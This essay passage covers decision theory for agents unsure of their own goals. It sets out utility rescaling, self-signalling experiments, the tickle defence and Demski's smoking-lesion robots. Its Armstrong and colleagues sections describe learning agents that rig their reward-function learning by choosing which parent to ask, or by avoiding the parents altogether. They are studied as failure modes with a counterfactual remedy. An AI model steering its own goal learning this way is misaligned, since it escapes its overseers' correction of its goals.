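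One proposal is to rescale the goals so that the gap in value between the best and worst options is the same under each. Here both gaps are already 10, so x and y tie. This assumes that both goals have equal stakes, which is hard to believe if one concerns children's lives and the other concerns dessert. Rescaling can also make the result depend on options nobody would take. If we add an option worth −10 under the first goal and 0 under the second, the gap under the first goal becomes 20, rescaling halves x's advantage, and y wins.

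Another proposal is to rescale the utilities so that each goal has the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 4.33 under the first goal and 3.54 under the second. Dividing each goal's utilities by its standard deviation gives x an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 / 4.33 = 1.15 and y one of 0.5 × 10 / 3.54 = 1.41, so the agent should choose y. This method takes every option into account instead of just the two extremes, and in that sense gives each goal equal influence. But it also assumes that equal influence is the right aim, and it needs a rule for counting options, such as whether v and w count as one option or two if they are nearly identical.

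The agent could instead look for something that matters equally under both goals. Suppose getting rid of a headache would add 2 to its utility on the first scale and 4 on the second. If that relief is worth the same under both goals, the utilities on the second scale are twice as large as they should be. Halving them gives x an expected utility of 5 and y an expected utility of 2.5, so x is the better choice. This method needs two shared outcomes, such as having the headache and not having it, because the difference between them sets the unit. A single shared outcome would fix only a common zero point.

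This last method seems the most reasonable when the hypotheses are about one person's tastes, since a headache probably feels much the same whether she prefers durian or mango. It is harder to apply to goals with nothing in common. Neither set of preferences implies that relief is worth the same under both goals, so that must be assumed separately.

For the same agent with the same evidence, the first method gives a tie, the second favors y and the third favors x. This disagreement matters less as the agent becomes more confident. When two goals rank a pair of options in opposite order by equal margins, a goal with probability 0.9 determines the choice unless we multiply the other goal's utilities by more than 9. With probability 0.99, the multiplier must exceed 99. Some decisions don't need a common scale, because one option is at least as good as the others under every goal. This was true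 when the booking machine let an owner who never made mistakes decide about the hotel.

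## How an agent can influence what it will conclude it wants

An agent that is still learning its goals may have reasons to prefer one conclusion about them to another. If it is unsure whether it wants to be a banker or a doctor, and banking is easier to succeed in, it would do better if it turned out to want to be a banker. It may also be able to influence which conclusion it reaches.

An agent could influence what it will conclude it wants in two ways. An act can cause a different conclusion by changing what the agent is told, as when someone takes her question to a friend who is sure to give the answer she likes. An act can also be evidence for a conclusion. A woman who gives money to a beggar has some evidence that she is generous, although the gift did not make her generous.

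### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue their goals while still learning what those goals are. Their main example is a child, undecided between banking and medicine, who will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. The child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", because that reward function is easy to satisfy, and 1 if the answer is "doctor".

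The rule that turns the answer into a goal is a reward-function learning process, because it assigns probabilities to competing reward functions given everything the agent has done and observed. Whether it counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of process |
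|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A process is riggable if its expected result depends on how the agent acts. In the last row, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother, and in doing so chooses a career.

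A process is unriggable if its expected result is the same for every policy, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues state this in terms of the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. In the career example, it means that

Σ P(h | policy) × P(banker | h), summed over possible histories h

has to be the same whichever parent the child asks. A history is a record of what the agent did and observed. The sum is 0.5 for both parents in the first two rows of the table.

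An uninfluenceable process must meet a stricter condition. Facts about the environment must determine how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. If the parents are sure to agree, either both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor", and the child can find out which by asking either one.

The process in the middle row fails this condition. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking the mother makes the child certain that banking is the right career, so if there were a fact about the right career, it would have to be banking. But asking the father makes the child certain of medicine, so by the same reasoning the fact would have to be medicine. It can't be both, so there is no such fact for the child to discover.

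### Why honest evidence cannot be steered

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her probability for a hypothesis to move in a direction of her choosing. If we average her possible posteriors, weighting each by the chance of the evidence that would produce it, we get her prior back:

Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = Σ P(H and E) = P(H), summed over the possible evidence E

The woman with the durian began with a 0.25 probability that it was spoiled. She had a 0.3 chance of a foul mouthful, which would raise this probability to 0.75, and a 0.7 chance of a pleasant one, which would lower it to about 0.036. The average is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.036 = 0.25. Cutting the fruit open might be a better test, and would then probably move her further from 0.25, but the average would still be 0.25. Any test that could make her more confident that the fruit was spoiled must also be able to make her less confident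 of it.

A child might give banking a probability of 0.5 and expect that to rise to 1 after a talk with their mother. Either the child already knows enough to be certain and should have started at 1, or the mother's answer creates the goal and it is a mistake to call the change a discovery.

The argument assumes that H is equally probable whichever test the agent picks. Armstrong and colleagues build this in, since their agents learn nothing about the environment from their own choice of policy. The assumption fails if the choice is itself evidence about H, as with the gift to the beggar.

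### What a riggable agent will give up

Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father would have left the child better off as either a banker or a doctor, so its choice is worse by both of the goals it might have.

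Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. They also prove that every riggable process can be made to lead to one by relabelling its reward functions, without changing the structure of the process.

The child's choice depends on where each scale's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. If we added 20 to every score on the doctor's scale, the doctor's reward would be 21 and the child would then ask the father. The extra 20 would cancel out if the choice of parent did not affect the chance of each goal. An agent that can choose its goal has to compare being satisfied as a banker with being satisfied as a doctor, and neither set of preferences provides that comparison.

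Unriggable processes can have problems too. In another example from the paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the flip, it can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. The chance that it will want White to win is 0.5 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

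Armstrong and colleagues show that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with two independent parents, the uninfluenceable process requires odd facts about the right goal. If both parents would say "banker", the right goal would be one and a half times the banker's rewards minus half the doctor's, and if they would disagree, it would be half the banker's rewards plus half the doctor's. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker's reward function. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't make the child's belief about the right career any more plausible, because two parents who recommend banking don't usually give their child a reason to avoid medicine.

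### Three mistakes in a simulated world

Armstrong and colleagues test how such agents behave by putting the career example on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its goal, and an agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half.

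The researchers trained this standard agent 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents, and compared it with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say. They treated the mother's answer as correct when calculating the true value of each plan.

| What the parents would say | The standard agent's plan | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Value for the agent that follows the mother |
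|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rule makes it a banker only after she has said so. It therefore takes four extra moves to ask her.

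In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, and it avoids them both. As long as it hasn't asked, it values the money at half of 10, which comes to 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for one move. Since it should have been a doctor, it actually gets nothing for the money and loses 0.1 for the move.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, this does no harm and the agent gets 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. The average of 5.2 and −0.3 is 2.45.

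This last failure depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the researchers had chosen the father, the standard agent would have been right every time. Refusing to ask is a more serious fault, because both parents would have given the same answer. All these results follow from the rules of a very small world, so they show what such a learning rule would lead a capable agent to do, but not how often real systems have one like it.

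### The counterfactual remedy and its cost

Suppose we tell a machine to pursue whatever goal someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. It can open the envelope, but nothing it does will change the goal. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling it instead to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if we had never turned the machine on. The machine could still write a note, but it would learn nothing from the note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

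This works for any reward-function learning process. The designers pick a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever the process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy. On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the second agent's goal was always what she would say. If the agent already knew her answer, it could work out its goal without visiting her.

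One drawback is that someone has to choose the default, and that choice can determine what the agent concludes it wants. A man who might come to want children by having them would reach one conclusion if his default were to have children and another if his default were to remain childless. The method prevents him from steering the conclusion, but it doesn't specify which default to use.

People also lose the ability to change the goal later. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They suggest looking for compromises that would be almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct. The basic off-switch game avoids the problem by assuming fixed preferences.

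### Preferences learned by counting

I think this test also explains what goes wrong when an agent learns its preferences by counting outcomes, as the hole-seeking agent did. This argument is mine, not Armstrong and colleagues'.

Suppose an agent knows its way around the frozen lake and starts with a count of 1 each for the frisbee, the hole and bare ice. Its preferred probability of the hole is then 1/3. This rises to 2/4 if the agent goes to the hole and falls to 1/4 if it goes to the frisbee. The expected result depends on what the agent does, so the process is riggable.

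Counting would be a valid way to learn about a source of outcomes that the agent couldn't affect. The chance that the next outcome was the hole would then be 1/3, and the average result would be 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, the same as before. The agent goes wrong when it picks an outcome and then counts it as if it hadn't chosen it.

An agent can change its preferences in this way without trying to. Suppose it happens to find the frisbee first, which gives the frisbee a count of 2 and a preferred probability of 1/2, and from then on always goes to whatever it prefers most. After ten more visits, the frisbee's preferred probability is 12/14, or about 0.86. The agent only pursued what it already preferred at each step, but it could have predicted the change from the start. A Bayesian who was certain that the evidence would raise her probability to 0.86 should already have put it at 0.86.

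How fast the agent drifts depends on how strongly it favours the outcome it most prefers. If it went to each outcome exactly as often as its preferences specified, it would behave like Pólya's urn. Starting from 1/2, the frisbee's preferred probability would be equally likely to rise to 3/5 or fall to 2/5, so on average it wouldn't change. The process would still be riggable, because other ways of acting would give a different average.

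An agent that planned ahead might deliberately let its preferences drift. If it judged its plans by the preferences it would have afterwards, it would have a reason to choose an outcome that was easy to repeat, such as standing on bare ice, and come to prefer it.

The counterfactual remedy would stop the drift by having the agent count the outcomes that some default policy would have produced, so that nothing the agent did would affect the totals. But the agent would then come to prefer whatever that policy usually leads to, which is no better as an account of what it wants. Making a process uninfluenceable does not ensure that it collects evidence about the right thing.

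### Acts that bring good news

Suppose a generous person would give money to a beggar with probability 0.9 and a selfish person would do so with probability 0.2. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to be either sees herself give. Her probability that she is generous is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If she had walked past, it would have been 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.11.

If she would like to be generous, she has a reason to give that has nothing to do with the beggar. Bodner and Prelec proposed a model of this motive, called self-signalling, in 1995. As Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, explain it, choosing x brings a person the ordinary utility of x and also some "diagnostic utility", which is

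Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) × P(θ), summed over the characteristics θ she might have

v(θ) is how pleased she would be to learn she has characteristic θ. Suppose it is 10 for being generous and 0 for being selfish, and her self-image starts at 5. Giving raises her self-image by 3.2 and walking past lowers it by 3.9, a difference of about 7.1. If she is selfish, losing the money has a utility of −3 for her, and the two kinds of utility have equal weight, she will give.

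Her choice can depend on whether she is selfish, even though she doesn't know whether she is, because the model divides her into two mechanisms. One selects her actions and responds to her real characteristics, which she can't observe by introspection. The other has access only to her actions and draws conclusions from them.

This is all consistent with the rule about averages. Before she acts, she has a 0.55 chance of giving and a 0.45 chance of walking past, so her expected belief is 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.5. But when she decides, she compares the belief she would have after giving with the very different belief she would have after walking past.

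### When she knows why she gave

The figure of 0.82 assumes that selfish people rarely give. If they also give in order to feel generous, a gift is much weaker evidence of generosity, and a woman who understands her own motive should take this into account. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish people who take their actions at face value, and get the whole benefit, from people who are fully aware of the motive and discount the evidence accordingly.

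Discounting can remove the benefit of giving without removing the motive to give. Suppose that everyone gives, so a gift leaves the woman's probability at 0.5, and that anyone who did walk past would have to be selfish. Giving keeps her self-image at 5, and walking past would reduce it to 0. That difference of 5 is greater than the 3 she loses by giving, so she gives every time and never learns anything about herself.

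If selfish people have a stronger dislike of giving, she may learn a little from what she does. If generous people always give and giving lowers a selfish person's utility by 6, the model has a stable solution in which two-thirds of selfish people give. A gift then raises the probability of being generous from 0.5 to 0.6. Holding that belief is worth exactly 6 more than being certain of one's selfishness, so selfish people have no reason to change what they do.

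In these calculations, the woman's act is only evidence of a characteristic she already has. If giving regularly makes people more generous, a real gift may also change the characteristic it is evidence of.

### Experiments on self-signalling

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two tests, they told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy type of heart, and told others the opposite. Keeping an arm in water cannot change someone's type of heart, but according to the Stanford University News Service, most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy one.

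Most of them also denied trying to change it. The few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis, as we would expect if they were discounting their own behaviour. Tversky thought the denial was essential, because people who knew they had tried to influence the result could not take much comfort from it.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can influence their conclusions in this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed. People don't know exactly how long they can bear cold water, so a student who holds on for a few more seconds can believe that she is finding out her limit.

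Tversky and Quattrone also discussed Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen or rejected each person from birth and that good works could not change his decision. But a single sinful deed would be enough evidence of rejection, so a Calvinist might have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic, who could make up for a sin or confess it. The woman who gives because she would learn too much about herself by walking past is in the same situation.

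Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether people would pay for good news. They asked 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean writing to sort 100 Korean characters by whether they looked more male or more female. The students then went through the characters again in a different order, this time guessing the sex of each character before it appeared and then classifying it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. A $40 bonus for the top three students depended on classifications in one group and on guesses in the other.

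Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she had earlier called female. If she now calls it male, she can feel that her guess was right. This doesn't make the guess more accurate, and she will probably lose money for misclassifying the character. To allow for ordinary changes of mind, the researchers counted how often students reversed an earlier classification that had agreed with their guess.

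| What the bonus depended on | Reversed the classification and so confirmed the guess | Reversed the classification and so contradicted the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% of trials |
| Guesses | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% of trials |

The difference was 6.6 percentage points when the bonus rewarded classifications and 14.8 when it rewarded guesses. Having just said "male" might make a character look more male to anybody, which could account for some of the effect in both groups. This doesn't explain as easily why the effect was more than twice as large when students had more reason to hope their guesses were right, though perhaps those students also kept their guesses more firmly in mind.

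These students were protecting a belief about how well they were doing rather than what they wanted. The field experiments in *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets* (Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues, 2012) come closer to studying beliefs about one's own values. A boat tour company photographed its passengers and offered to sell them the prints. At the usual price of $15, 23% bought one, and at $5, 64% did. When passengers could name their own price, only 55% bought one, although they could pay $5 or less. These buyers paid $6.43 on average.

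Gneezy and colleagues think some passengers went without the photograph because paying too little would have made them feel bad about themselves. In a similar test at a theme park, the share of riders who bought a photograph fell from 8.39% to 4.49% when half of whatever they paid went to charity, while the average payment rose from $0.92 to $5.33. Not buying resembles the simulated agent's refusal to ask its parents, because people who don't buy avoid producing clear evidence of how much they care about a sick child.

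Embarrassment in front of the seller is another possible explanation. But at a restaurant in Vienna where diners choose what to pay, customers who put their money in an envelope paid €0.71 more on average than those who paid at the counter. Wanting to impress the owner therefore can't be the only explanation. The difference disappeared when customers learned that others had paid an average of €6. Some of the passengers may also have disliked having to think of a price.

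### The tickle defence

Decision theorists disagree about whether an act's being good news is a reason to do it. In *Causal Decision Theory* (published online in 2022), Eells describes evidential decision theory as the view that an agent should do whatever would be the best evidence that things will go well for her. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* explains that in Jeffrey's version this means choosing the act with the highest desirability, whereas causal decision theory counts only what depends causally on the act.

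The usual example is an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking. That looks like a mistake, because giving up the pleasure would not protect anyone from cancer.

Eells and others answered with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion affects what people do by giving them a desire to smoke. Someone who notices the desire, or "tickle", already has the bad news, and acting on it adds nothing:

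P(lesion | desire and smoking) = P(lesion | desire)

Eells's argument does not require the desire to be a distinctive feeling. If the lesion can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Evidential and causal decision theory then recommend the same choice. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* also questions whether the case separates the two theories.

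The defence also applies to the beggar case. Suppose generous people feel an urge to give 17 times in 18 and selfish people feel it one time in six. Both types act on the urge 95% of the time when they feel it, and give only 5% of the time when they don't. A generous person then gives with probability 0.9 and a selfish person with probability 0.2, as before. If the woman notices an urge, her probability of being generous rises to 0.85 and stays there whether or not she gives. If she notices no urge, it falls to 0.06, and forcing herself to give won't raise it.

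So a person who can see all her own motives has nothing to gain from self-signalling. The defence seems right about her, but it assumes more self-knowledge than the students with their arms in cold water apparently had. It also cannot help an agent that cannot introspect.

### An agent that cannot see its own utility function

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes robots of this kind. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision module uses the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each action. The belief module has no access to the utility function or the calculation, so it has no tickle to detect. It can infer what the robot wants only from the robot's actions.

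Half the robots love smoking and value it at 10, while the other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. Robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot knows all this except which kind it is.

A robot that follows causal decision theory reasons that smoking does not affect the hunter. If it is a smoke-lover, its decision module calculates an expected value of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 for smoking and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 for not smoking, so it smokes.

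Evidential decision theory makes smoking look dangerous. If all smoke-lovers smoked and hardly any other robots did, a robot that smoked would be almost certain to be on the list. Its expected utility would be about −90 if it smoked and nearly 0 if it didn't, so smoke-lovers would stop. But if they all stopped, smoking would no longer be evidence of being on the list, and they would start again. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally smokes at random. If robots that don't love smoking do so 1% of the time, a calculation by a commenter on the post implies that smoke-lovers will smoke about 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 0.6 chance of being on the list, and its decision module values both options at about −50.

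These smoke-lovers give up a pleasure worth 10 because of what smoking would reveal about their own desires, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Choosing a policy in advance helps evidential decision theory with some other puzzles, but not with this one. Demski accepts that the design is bad, but he thinks it is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and not a particularly bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

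Another commenter objected that the robot is inconsistent because its decision module uses the smoke-lover's utilities even in the case where it turns out not to be a smoke-lover. If the robot used each utility function only in the case where it is its own, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and not smoking would be worth −50. Both kinds of robot would calculate this and smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of what a robot wanted. I think this is a good reply to using the case as an argument against evidential decision theory.

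The same commenter constructed a case that seems to favour evidential decision theory. In it, robots don't mind being destroyed, but smoking makes smoke-lovers happy at first and terribly ill later. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy, and −90 to one that would survive. Since the hunter destroys all smoke-lovers, they ought to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory thinks it has an even chance of surviving, so it values smoking at −40 and refrains. One that follows evidential decision theory reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter must be about to destroy it, and smoking is worth 10.

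In reply, Demski sketched a rule that gives the intuitive answer in both cases. The agent supposes that it will take an action and works out what this would reveal about its desires. Keeping that information fixed, it scores the action by how much better it is than the alternative. For a smoke-lover in the original case, smoking scores 10 and not smoking scores -10, so the robot smokes. Demski called the rule somewhat contrived. It works only for choices between two options, and his argument for the original case assumes from the start that smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover.

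A third commenter thought that refraining, as causal decision theory recommends, was right in the second case, and retold the case with a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Someone who doesn't know which she is, and lives among people who are mostly evil, should leave it alone. But a real person could imagine holding the sword and notice a warm feeling at the thought of the heroic deeds. An evil person would not have that feeling, so even before touching the sword she would have evidence that she was good.
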